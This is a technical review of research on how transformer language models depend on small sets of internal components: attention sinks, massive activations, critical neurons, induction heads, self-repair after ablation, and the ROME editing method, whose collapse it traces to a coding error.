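An attention head scores each available token by comparing that token's key vector with the current token's query vector. The softmax function then turns the scores into proportions that sum to one. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes a widely discussed consequence, which is that a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. In Llama and other widely used models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads.

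The constant vector makes this easy because its key is almost the same in every text, so a head can learn queries that match it by default. Suppose a head gives the first token a score of 5 and ten other tokens a score of 0. The first token then receives 94% of the attention. If one of the others is relevant and scores 9, it receives 98% and the first token drops to about 2%.

The head also receives a nearly constant contribution from a sink. Mingjie Sun and colleagues separated the contributions of spike tokens from those of all other tokens and found that the spike tokens added almost the same vector everywhere. Attending to the sink is therefore close to switching the head off. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that when heads with sinks attend to something else, they mostly attend to nearby tokens. They see the sink as a way for a head to ignore distant context that doesn't help predict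 the next word.

### What sets off the amplifier

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) challenged part of this account in October. If SiLU changed its input little, the input and output would have about the same direction and size. In Llama-2-7B, their cosine similarity is 0.97 and the ratio of their sizes is 0.81. Mao and colleagues consider this the only one of their six models that approximately satisfies the assumption. A distilled DeepSeek model comes fairly close (0.92 and 0.77), so the count depends on the threshold chosen. But the approximation clearly fails in QwQ-32B (0.30 and 0.12) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.23 and 0.16).

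But the quadratic growth doesn't depend on it. Mao and colleagues prove that if one input channel takes a very large value x while the others stay fixed, the block's output approaches x² times a fixed vector. In that limit, SiLU drops the neurons whose gate value is negative and lets the rest through.

The bigger disagreement is over what triggers the massive activations. Mao and colleagues attribute them to a single input channel, which they call the massive activation gating channel. In Llama-3.2-1B this is channel 894. In one example, the first token had a value of 8.8 in that channel after normalisation and below 2 in every other channel. The channel's weights feed almost entirely into one neuron. In Llama-2-7B, the trigger is channel 310, and its weights feed mainly into two neurons. One of them is neuron 7,890, where the super weight begins.

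To test the idea, they fed the block random vectors and moved the largest value into channel 894. The output spiked, but not when they moved the largest value into channel 0 or channel 1,742 instead. They then ran ten ordinary sentences through the model and overwrote channel 894 on the first token. At −7.5 or below, the massive activations disappeared, and the first token's share of attention in the next layer fell from 0.89 to about 0.46. Part of the remaining share is unavoidable because the first token always attends fully to itself. In a ten-token sentence, even attention would still give it a share of 0.29.

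The same experiment undermines the claim that one channel controls the spike. The first token's share stayed near 0.89 for every value down to −2.5, including zero. In the formula, a channel set to zero adds nothing to the x² term. Mao and colleagues report that the massive activations persist across this range, but show an example only at +25. If they do persist at zero, other channels must also be able to set off the amplifier. That fits the March account, in which the trigger direction is spread over several channels, better than it fits control by a single channel. A direction that lies mostly along one channel would be consistent with most of the evidence from both teams.

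*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) attributes more of the spike to normalisation, which in these models also multiplies each channel by a learned factor. In layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, where the spike appears, the first token's content is concentrated in channels with large factors, so it enters the feed-forward block already enlarged. When Shi and colleagues removed this normalisation step, the spike still formed but was much smaller. When they removed the feed-forward block instead, large values still appeared in the middle layers and then faded, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that massive activations emerge only in that one layer.

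A large learned factor might also produce the outlier of 8.8 in channel 894, but the two studies have no model in common. The teams also seem to disagree about where the spike begins. Shi and colleagues place it in layer 6 of Llama-3.1-8B, while Mao and colleagues find it in the second layer of a DeepSeek model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B. They may differ because they use different criteria for when a spike has emerged.

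### Training models without spikes

All these experiments used models that were already trained, so they can't show whether a model could have learned to work without the spike. To find out, Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with seven billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one design choice at a time. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave more than 30% of its attention, on average, to some token in the first half of a 64-token text.

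| Design | Perplexity | Heads with a sink (%) | Largest spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7 | 520 |
| Same, but normalising attention inputs only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0 | 92 |
| Squashing each entry separately instead of normalising | 10.0 | 61.0 | 153 |
| Attention gate that depends on the token | 10.0 | 4.5 | 202 |
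| Fixed attention gate | 10.1 | 42.2 | 1,922 |
| Training only on predictions from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0 | 38,470 |

Normalising each block's output limits how much the block can add to the residual stream at once. The largest spike fell by 86%, and perplexity improved slightly. In the variant whose largest activation was 92, no value qualified as a massive activation. About as many heads had sinks as before, so a sink can form without a spike. Conversely, the model trained only on long contexts had a spike ten times larger than the standard model's but far fewer sinks.

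Spikes can also form without this particular amplifier. A model with GeLU feed-forward blocks, an older design that doesn't multiply two readings together, developed a spike of 3,369. Models with purely linear feed-forward blocks, or with only attention blocks, still reached over 600 by building up the value across several layers.

Mingjie Sun and colleagues had earlier removed massive activations from GPT-2 in a different way. They gave every attention head an extra learned key and value that belong to no token, so that it had a constant to attend to from the start. The model performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 and developed no massive activations. When they instead added a dummy token at the start of each text, the model still developed them.

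These results are good evidence that a model can predict text equally well without massive activations. However, they come only from fairly short training runs, with one reported result per design, and are mostly measurements of perplexity. Deleting super experts from DeepSeek-R1 showed that a model can lose a whole ability even when its perplexity changes little.

### Gated attention and released models

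The gate in the table comes from Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models. After a head has collected information from other tokens, the model multiplies the result by a number between 0 and 1:

Y′ = Y × σ(XW)

Here Y is the head's output, X is the current token's normalised vector, W holds the gate's learned weights, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When a head finds nothing useful, the gate can multiply its output by almost zero, so the head doesn't need a sink. The gate has to respond to the current token, since a fixed gate left most of the sinks in place in Shangwen Sun's experiments.

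Gating lowered the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. In a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion weights, it lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 and raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 58.8% to 60.8%. A smaller dense model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens improved less, with perplexity falling from 6.18 to 6.13. Gated models also tolerated higher learning rates. At one setting, the ungated model failed to train, while the gated one reached a perplexity of 7.08.

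Developers probably have to build the gate in from the start. Shi and colleagues added one to Qwen3-4B during fine-tuning, and the model scored 49.5% on MMLU, compared with 53.6% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 models use gated attention in one layer out of four. The other layers use a form of attention without softmax, which also removes the pressure to form a sink. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, found that the largest activation in each of four Qwen3.5 models ranged from 122 to about 1,850, compared with 35,328 in the previous generation's Qwen3-32B. The change in attention is a plausible cause, but the generations differ in other respects, and Chen and colleagues make no causal claim.

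Of the 24 recent open models in the survey, 20 still had massive activations by the 2024 definition. The largest activation was 43,008 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 696,320 in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Mixture-of-experts models had smaller largest activations than dense models of similar size, by a factor of 23 in one pair and 14 in another.

Gemma 3 and gpt-oss both produce enormous values, even though they have components similar to the changes that suppressed spikes in the training experiments. Gemma 3 normalises the output of each block, and gpt-oss gives every head a learned way to attend to nothing. Gemma's values may be this large because the learned factors after normalisation can enlarge the output again. Chen and colleagues also found that Gemma's values build up gradually over many layers instead of jumping in one, so a limit on each block may not prevent them.

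### Whether the fragility is needed

Two other studies support the view that spikes do something useful. One of them, *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), gave small models, with 160 and 290 million weights, a separate protected channel for their answers. The spike on the first token reappeared inside the new channel, and pressure to keep that channel sparse made it larger. This is evidence against the idea that spikes are a side effect of making one residual stream do several jobs, because the separate channel should then have removed them. The result shows that training readily produces spikes under more than one design, but not that a model needs them, since changes to normalisation and attention have removed them without raising perplexity.

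Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, propose that massive activations protect a network against small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. Many neurons switch on when their input rises above zero. If a neuron's input is 0.1, a change of −0.2 switches it off, but if a massive activation has added 50, the neuron stays on. They found that massive activations and this kind of robustness emerged together during training in several types of network.

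They then zeroed the four largest activations in a small GPT trained on Shakespeare. Its accuracy fell from 63.5% to 26.0%, and the proportion of predictions that survived an attack fell from 59.4% to 2.0%. Zeroing four random activations had little effect. But zeroing a large constant is known to severely damage a model, so this test can't show whether the drops came from losing a protective spike or from the zeroing itself. Fixing the activations at their mean and then reducing them gradually would be more informative. If the proposal is right, a model without spikes might match a standard one on perplexity and still be easier to attack. Shangwen Sun's team did not test this.

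Shi and colleagues tested more directly whether a model can learn to work without the constant. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, they blanked the first token's input to attention in every layer after the spike had formed. Average accuracy on five tests fell from 64.4% to 37.9%. When they fine-tuned the model with the blanking already in place, it reached 62.2%. The original fine-tuned model therefore depended heavily on the constant, but a short period of training made it largely unnecessary. The model may still have used the blanked position as a sink, because softmax gives some weight even to a token with a score of zero.

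Together with the training experiments, this makes it unlikely that language ability requires a spike. The standard architecture makes training likely to route a shared constant through a few numbers, and the finished network then depends on them. Other designs reach the same perplexity without this routing, and fine-tuning can later remove much of the dependence.

Models without spikes aren't necessarily sturdier. They might rely on another small set of weights that is harder to find because it produces no extreme values. One could test this directly by deleting the most influential weights from Shangwen Sun's standard and spike-free models, which have the same size and training data.

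### Distorted measurements

Spikes also interfere with tools for reading a model's internals. One such tool is a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property in the model's activations, such as whether a noun is plural. Researchers sometimes compress the activations first by keeping only the few directions in which the activations vary most.

A spike can dominate those directions. Suppose that one token in 50 has a value of 8,000 in some channel and the rest have zero, while 1,500 other channels each have a variance of 1. The spike channel then accounts for 99.9% of the total variance, although it only shows which tokens spiked. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found this pattern in real models. One or two directions explained 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with very large activations there, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, while it took hundreds in models without them.

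Whether a model appears to have large spikes can depend on which tokens a researcher includes. *Model Internal Sleuthing* lists Llama-3-8B among the models without them, with a maximum of 30 to 40. But Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that 99.8% of the tokens in that model's vocabulary produce a spike when they come first. The results probably differ because *Model Internal Sleuthing* measured words later in the sentence. Leaving out the first token, or rescaling each channel before compressing, should avoid much of the problem.

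Spikes distort measures of how similar two activations are in the same way. In the four-number example, tokens A and B score as practically identical once they share a spike, whatever their other values. Mingjie Sun and colleagues cite earlier work on GPT-2 in which a few channels with values of up to 3,000 dominated several standard similarity measures.

Attention maps are misleading for a related reason. Many heads attend to the first token of a text because they have no information to contribute, so a researcher who takes attention as a sign of importance would wrongly conclude that this token influences nearly every later prediction.

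Steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour, should also work poorly on a spike token. With the spikes from the example, adding 5 to an ordinary channel changes its normalised value by less than 0.01, so the change would barely affect later blocks.

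## Small sets of neurons and attention heads

Researchers found the super weight and massive activations because they involve extreme values. A model might also depend on a group of parts where removing any one does little harm but removing all of them breaks the model. Such a group is harder to find, because switching off one part at a time would make each one look unimportant.

### The search for critical neurons

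In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues searched for such groups in 21 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. They added random noise to the vectors that represent a 30-token Wikipedia passage, ran the model on 100 noisy copies, and ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed on average. They then masked the top neuron (set its activation to zero), then the top two, and so on until perplexity had risen tenfold. The neurons masked at that point are the model's critical neurons.

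The ranking makes the search feasible because the method runs only one test for each neuron it adds. Even with just 1,000 candidates, testing every possible set of four would take about 41 billion tests.

In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the search found three critical neurons. The model's answer to "What is the capital of France?" changed as follows:

| Neurons masked | Probability of "Paris" | Rank among all tokens |
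|---|---|---|
| First | 0.738 | 1 |
| First and second | 0.457 | 1 |
| All three | 0.000005 | 30,698 |

Masking the second neuron lowered the probability by 38%. Masking the third divided it by about 90,000, and the model then answered every test question with a string of backslashes.

Qin and colleagues masked every combination of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to check that they matter jointly. The intact model has a perplexity of 17.9. Masking the neurons one at a time raised perplexity by 0.2 to 0.6, and the four increases add up to only 1.6. Masking any three raised it to at most 24.9, while masking all four raised it to about 1.6 million.

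Twelve of the 21 models needed five or fewer masked neurons to reach the threshold, but Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct needed 45. Model size predicts this number poorly, since the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models both needed three. The larger sets may contain neurons that don't matter, because the search adds neurons in order of rank and never removes any. If a few important neurons ranked low, the set would also include many irrelevant ones ranked above them.

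"Collapse" also covers very different outcomes. The perplexity of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rose from 7.4 to 101, and the search found no set that raised it a hundredfold. The rise of up to 20 orders of magnitude reported in the abstract comes from Gemma-7B, not from the 72-billion-weight model to which the abstract attributes it. That model went from 10.2 to about 22,400, a little over three orders. Gemma's perplexity reached 6 × 10²¹, far above the 256,000 it would score by guessing uniformly over its vocabulary. The damaged Gemma was therefore giving almost all its probability to wrong tokens, so the increase beyond 256,000 reflects misplaced confidence rather than lost knowledge.

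Three of the largest models scored zero on seven benchmarks after masking. One of the benchmarks consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each, so random guessing would score about 25%. The models scored zero because the grading required a readable answer and they could no longer write one, so these scores can't show how much of their knowledge survived.

### Critical neurons and massive activations

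Qin and colleagues seem to use "neuron" more broadly than usual, for any entry in the output of one of the model's matrices. If so, a neuron "in the down projection", where they found most of the critical ones, is the amount that one feed-forward block adds to one channel of the residual stream. They also count over 1.1 billion neurons in Qwen2.5-72B, which suggests a different definition, because the model has only about 2.4 million in the usual sense.

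Massive activations first appear in exactly these entries, so the critical neurons may simply be where a model produces them. The search would tend to find massive activations because it measures absolute changes. An activation of 1,000 that changes by 10% scores 100, while one of 0.2 that doubles scores only 0.2. Qin and colleagues found the same three neurons in the DeepSeek model with 16 different passages in five languages, as one would expect if the neurons carry a constant. Critical neurons also cluster in the first and last layers, where models create massive activations and later cancel them.

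The best evidence comes from an experiment in which they multiplied the critical neurons' activations by various factors instead of only masking them.

| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct perplexity | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 |
| 1 (intact) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 (masked) | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
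| −5 | 189 | 401 |

Reversing the sign of these activations did far less damage than zeroing them. If later layers simply read information from the activations, reversing the sign should do more damage, because it moves them twice as far from their usual values. Normalisation could explain the result, because a large negative value shrinks the other channels just as much as a large positive one.

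Normalisation could also explain why the neurons matter only jointly. In the earlier example of a token with spikes of 1,000 and −600, normalisation shrinks an ordinary value of 2 to about 0.003. One remaining spike is enough to keep the value near zero, so removing only the first raises it to just 0.007, while removing both raises it to 1.79.

This can't be the whole explanation, because both models broke down with spikes at 30% of their usual size, which would still dominate the ordinary channels. Deleting Llama-7B's super weight left a quarter of the spike in place, and that model also broke down.

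Qin and colleagues say they ruled out that the critical neurons are "scale outliers". Their main test was to repeat the masking at 16-, 32- and 64-bit precision, which gave nearly identical results. This shows that rounding errors don't cause the collapse, but not that the masked activations were of ordinary size. They also report that masking left the normalisation values in every layer completely unchanged. That is hard to believe if they computed these values from the residual stream, because masking changes what a block adds to it.

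A comparison with other rankings is better evidence for their view. In three large models, masking up to 1,000 of the neurons with the largest activations raised perplexity much less than masking the few critical ones. If this ranking covered the down projections' outputs on the first token, it should have included the spikes. Qin and colleagues leave the link with attention sinks to future work. Publishing the size of each critical neuron's activation on each token would do much to settle the question.

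### The same pattern in vision-language models

In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) studied two models that describe images. They ranked neurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B by activation size. Masking four neurons in the down projections was enough to break the model, and the same four did so for all ten object types they tested.

Two of these neurons are in layer 1 and two are in layer 30, counting from zero. LLaVA's language model is derived from Llama-2-7B, which creates spikes in two channels in layer 1 and cancels them in layer 30. One neuron per channel in each layer would make four, so the critical neurons are very likely the ones that create and cancel the spikes. Checking whether they write to channels 1,415 and 2,533 would test this.

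The second model, InstructBLIP, collapsed only after Lu and colleagues masked between 1,000 and 14,400 neurons in its down projections, depending on the object. They conclude that InstructBLIP is more robust. This is doubtful because its language model descends from Llama-7B, which breaks when it loses a single super weight, and fine-tuning did not move the super weights in the models Yu and colleagues checked.

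A more likely explanation is that they ranked InstructBLIP's neurons differently, multiplying each activation by its gradient. Gradients measure the effect of only very small changes, and small changes to critical neurons seem to have almost no effect. Reducing them by 20% in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct changed perplexity only from 5.54 to 5.52. A ranking that relies on gradients could therefore place the most important neurons far down the list. Qin and colleagues also found that ranking by gradient missed these neurons.

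Perplexity can make the collapse look more sudden than it is. When Lu and colleagues masked neurons in LLaVA's gate projections one by one, a measure of how well the model's descriptions matched the images fell from 31 to 21 before perplexity changed much. They regard scores from 15 to 22 as no better than chance, so the descriptions were already nearly useless by then.

Lu and colleagues had to mask 17 to 30% of the neurons in LLaVA's vision encoder before its descriptions stopped matching the images. Perplexity rose only a few-fold, compared with several thousandfold after they masked the four language neurons. The damage from masking vision neurons was at least partly specific to vision, while masking the language neurons left the model unable to describe anything.

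### Induction heads

Critical neurons seem to support nearly everything a model does. Induction heads, a small set of attention heads, have a much more specific function. They continue patterns from earlier in the text, and they contribute to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from its prompt without changes to its weights.

Suppose that a story introduces a character called Velmar Quist, and that each name is one token. When "Velmar" appears again, two heads in different layers can work together to predict "Quist":

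1. At the first "Quist", a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before it. It adds a vector to the residual stream of "Quist" that encodes the fact that "Velmar" came before.
2. At the second "Velmar", the induction head, in a later layer, looks for a token that followed "Velmar". Its query matches the key of the first "Quist", so it attends there and raises the score of "Quist" as the next token.

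Without the earlier head, the induction head could match the second "Velmar" to the first one but couldn't find what came next. The procedure works for names that never appeared in training, because the prompt supplies the content. So the heads are necessary for completing the name but don't store it.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, in both large and small models. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) summarises their evidence that the heads emerge abruptly early in training and that ablating them eliminates most in-context learning. It also cites a 2023 study by Bansal and colleagues, who removed heads in order of copying score, lowest first. The model's total copying capacity fell almost linearly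 from the start, which suggests that nearly all heads contribute to copying. Finding the earlier match seems to depend on far fewer heads.

Crosbie and Shutova tested larger, widely used models in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024). They used abstract patterns and ordinary language tasks, with a few worked examples in each prompt. Ablating around 1% of the heads was enough to reduce the models' ability to learn from the examples. Performance fell at least as much when they left the heads in place but prevented them from attending to the tokens that continue a pattern. A head may do several things, and removing it stops all of them, so this narrower intervention is better evidence that the models rely on the matching itself.

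Removing any heads may do some harm, so it is also important to compare the effect with that of removing other heads. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) removes the 2% of heads in each layer that look most like induction heads and, as a separate control, the same number of random heads.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. It finds that function-vector heads drive in-context learning more than induction heads do. The two sets have few heads in common, but heads of each kind also score fairly high on the measure used to identify the other. Removing the strongest induction heads may therefore also remove some of the function-vector mechanism, which could lead an experimenter to overestimate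 the importance of induction heads.

The choice of task may also explain some of the disagreement. A head that copies from the prompt can continue a repeated sequence, but it can't supply the opposite of "hot" if "cold" isn't in the prompt. So the results are compatible if induction heads are necessary for repeating patterns and function-vector heads matter more for tasks that require a word that isn't in the prompt. Crosbie and Shutova's results on ordinary language tasks are harder to explain this way, unless their ablations also removed function-vector heads.

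### Self-repair

Self-repair can hide most of the effect of removing a part. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a language model with seven billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. They removed one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then measured how later layers changed the logit of the most likely answer, which is its score before the softmax.

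When McGrath and colleagues removed layer 18 in one example, the attention in layer 20 began to contribute much more to the answer. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the most likely token's score (its logit), also lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. An earlier hypothesis attributed such backups to dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Their model was trained without dropout, which ruled this out as a general explanation.

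*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) tests single attention heads in several models on text similar to their training data. It defines self-repair as the difference between what a head adds directly to the correct token's logit and how much that logit falls when the head is removed.

Some of this compensation requires no backup component at all. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream slightly smaller, and the final normalisation step then enlarges everything that remains. If S is the size of the stream before the removal and S′ its size afterwards, the change in the logit when no other part responds is

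Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δhead

where Δhead is the change in the head's direct contribution. Suppose that the right token has a logit of 15, the head adds 0.5, and removing it makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term is then +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21, because normalisation has replaced nearly 60% of what the head contributed.

Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation makes up for 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. Self-repair varies greatly from one token to the next, and zeroing a head sometimes even raises the correct token's logit. Rushing and Nanda also mention that induction heads don't seem to benefit from self-repair, which would help explain why removing them does so much damage.

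Other heads do have identifiable backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, examined the task of completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". In GPT-2-small, three "name mover" heads help supply "Mary". On such sentences, the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John" by an average of 2.57. Removing all three heads lowers this margin only to 2.29.

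Eight backup heads account for much of the difference. Their combined direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68 when the name movers are deleted. When Gong and colleagues held the backup heads at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. A developer who deleted the three name movers to remove this ability would leave almost 90% of the margin in place.

Gong and colleagues look for such backups by measuring the effect of ablating each head before and after removing the main ones, then ranking the heads by how much that effect grows. This method scored 0.94 at identifying the eight known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. They also prove that the usual measurements on the intact model, such as a part's activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone, can fail to distinguish a completely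 inactive backup from an irrelevant part.

Real backups may already be active before anything fails. The eight heads were contributing before the ablation, and their response grew steadily as Gong and colleagues removed more name movers. Ahmad and colleagues propose that apparent backups oppose the main signal even in the intact model, and seven of the ten heads they could test on the same task in GPT-2-small fit this account.

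Ablation misleads in much the same way in either case. Suppose the main heads contribute 10 points and the backups 4, but the backups' contribution rises to 11 when the main heads are removed. Removing the main heads then lowers the total by only 3 points, and removing the backups lowers it by 4. Removing both lowers it by 14, twice the sum of those losses. In GPT-2-small, removing both sets of heads did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the separate ablations. Testing parts one by one would underrate both sets, just as it underrates each of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

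### When general damage looks specific

Ablation can also make a part look more specialised than it is if the researcher doesn't test the model on unrelated tasks. After losing its three critical neurons, the DeepSeek model could not name the capital of France, but it also could not name the author of *Romeo and Juliet* or add 2 and 2.

Milder damage is harder to recognise because it can hurt long answers most, as losing super experts seems to have done in DeepSeek-R1. Suppose an ablation gives a model a 2% chance of a fatal mistake at every token, whatever the subject. The model would still complete 82% of ten-token answers without such a mistake, but only about 2% of 200-token answers. If the short answers were facts and the long ones were mathematical solutions, the ablated part would look like a mathematics module.

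A useful control is to check whether other ablations that do about as much damage produce the same pattern. Gong and colleagues did this for the name movers. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in their effects on the task and the model's output. When they removed these sets instead, their method scored only 0.40 at finding the known backups, slightly worse than chance. The backups were therefore responding specifically to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general.

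## Single fact edits that break a model

Model editing can break a model by adding a new fact, whereas the experiments so far removed or disturbed something the model relied on. Most edits barely affect the rest of the model, but a few leave it unable to write a sentence.

### How ROME changes a fact

The best-known editing method is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where a model recalls a fact, using a technique called causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL predicts "Seattle". They added noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually ruins the prediction, and then restored one internal state at a time to its value from the undisturbed run. If restoring a state brings "Seattle" back, that state presumably carries the fact.

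Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, feed-forward blocks accounted for more of the effect than attention did (up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6).

ROME therefore treats the down projection W of one middle layer as a store of keys and values. The key k is the vector of neuron activations at the subject's last token, and the value Wk is what the block adds to the residual stream there. ROME computes the key as an average over 50 short random prefixes placed before the subject, so that the edit will work in different contexts. It then searches for a new value v\* that makes the model give the new answer without changing how it completes "Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes the matrix:

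Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The first bracket is the difference between the value the matrix should return and the one it returns now. C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary Wikipedia text, and its inverse reduces the change along directions that many other keys use. The denominator is a scalar that scales the change so that Ŵk equals v\* exactly. The update has rank one because each of its rows is a multiple of the same vector.

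Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that an edit should make more likely than the true ones. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more likely than the old one in essentially every case, and in 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, the right answer was the more likely one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. However, each edit works in only one direction, so changing the model's answers about the Space Needle does not change its answers about Seattle's iconic landmark.

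### Collapse after one edit

A few edits did severe damage that these averages didn't show. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, applied the CounterFact edits one at a time, each to a fresh copy of the model. Running a full set of benchmarks on tens of thousands of edited models would have taken too long, so they measured each model's perplexity on 50 sentences and counted anything above 1,000 as a collapse. They then ran benchmarks on the worst case for each original model.

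| Model | Edits causing collapse | Perplexity, before and after | PIQA (%) | HellaSwag (%) | LAMBADA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77 | 68 → 179,838 | 70.8 → 52.7 | 40.0 → 25.7 | 44.6 → 0.0 |
| GPT-J | 85 | 50 → 184,391 | 75.4 → 51.9 | 49.5 → 26.2 | 61.4 → 0.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21 | 37 → 7,751 | 78.5 → 50.9 | 57.1 → 26.1 | 68.1 → 0.1 |

One edit to one matrix left the model scoring no better than random guessing, which would get 50% on PIQA, 25% on HellaSwag and zero on LAMBADA. Fewer than 0.4% of the edits did this, which explains why earlier evaluations missed it.

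Locality, the usual check for side effects, also failed to detect the damage. It measures whether the model still gives the same answers to unrelated questions. One edit to GPT-2 XL, which made Microsoft the manufacturer of an Apple product called Motion, had a perfect locality score but left the model with a perplexity of 6,275. Another, which changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto, had a locality score of zero but did not change the model's perplexity.

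In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the edits that caused collapse involved a subject that was a single common word at the start of the prompt, such as "Minecraft" or "Canada". In Llama-2-7B, the subjects were names ending in a full stop, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr."

Yang and colleagues collected the 107 distinct edits that broke at least one model and applied them to Llama-2-7B one after another. Perplexity rose to about 119 billion. After 107 sequential ordinary ROME edits, it was 37.5, almost exactly where it had started. So the damage depended much more on which facts they edited than on how many.

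### Two keys that should match

Two groups independently traced the collapse to the code that implements ROME. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found no reason in the method's mathematics for some updates to be so large. They then noticed that the code doesn't use the averaged key k everywhere. In two places it uses the key for the bare prompt, with no prefix. If b is the bare key, the code computes

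Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wb)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀb)

This makes little difference if k and b are similar. If they are nearly at right angles (after the adjustment by C), the denominator is close to zero and the update becomes very large.

A 1 × 2 matrix is enough to show the effect. Let W = (1, 1) and let C be the identity matrix, which drops out of the formula. The averaged key is (2, 1), the bare key is (−1, 2.01), and the edit should make the output 8. The correct formula gives a denominator of 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, while the faulty one gives 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2.01 = 0.01.

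| | Before the edit | Correct formula | Faulty formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | (1, 1) | (3, 2) | (1,399, 700) |
| Output for the averaged key (2, 1) | 3 | 8 | 3,498 |
| Output for the bare key (−1, 2.01) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 8 |
| Output for an unrelated key (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 700 |

The faulty edit works perfectly on the bare prompt, so testing only that prompt would not reveal the fault. For almost any other input, the edited layer adds a huge vector to the residual stream.

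*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), first titled *The Fall of ROME*, measured the actual denominators in ROME's weight update. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for edits that caused collapse and 9.60 for ordinary edits. In Llama-2-7B, the averages were 0.01 and 2.63. The numerators differed far less between the two groups of edits.

Yang and colleagues also found why the two keys differ so much for these subjects. A one-word subject at the start of a prompt is the first token, and in GPT-2 XL the keys of first tokens are unlike those of any later token. Putting a prefix before the subject gives it an ordinary key. Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B did not collapse this way only because their software adds a special start token to every input. When the researchers removed that token, these models collapsed too.

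Using the averaged key throughout prevents the collapse. Across the edits that had broken GPT-2 XL, perplexity never rose above 70.7, compared with 68.8 for the unedited model. But only 5% of these edits successfully inserted the new fact in GPT-2 XL, 31% in GPT-J and 19% in Llama-2-7B. The toy example shows why. The correct formula leaves the output for the bare key at 1.02 instead of 8. When Yang and colleagues also put a random prefix before the test prompts, between 91% and 100% of the edits worked, though at most a third carried over to paraphrases. This repair is awkward because someone asking who created Minecraft won't normally begin with unrelated text.

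The collapse therefore came mainly from a coding error and is little evidence of how fragile the edited layer is. After Gupta and colleagues fixed the error, GPT-J kept its general abilities through 5,000 edits in a row and preferred the new answer for 97.9% of the edited facts, compared with 62.4% under the original code. A version that uses the bare key everywhere also avoided collapse, so an unusual key causes damage only when the keys are mismatched.

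### A likely link to massive activations

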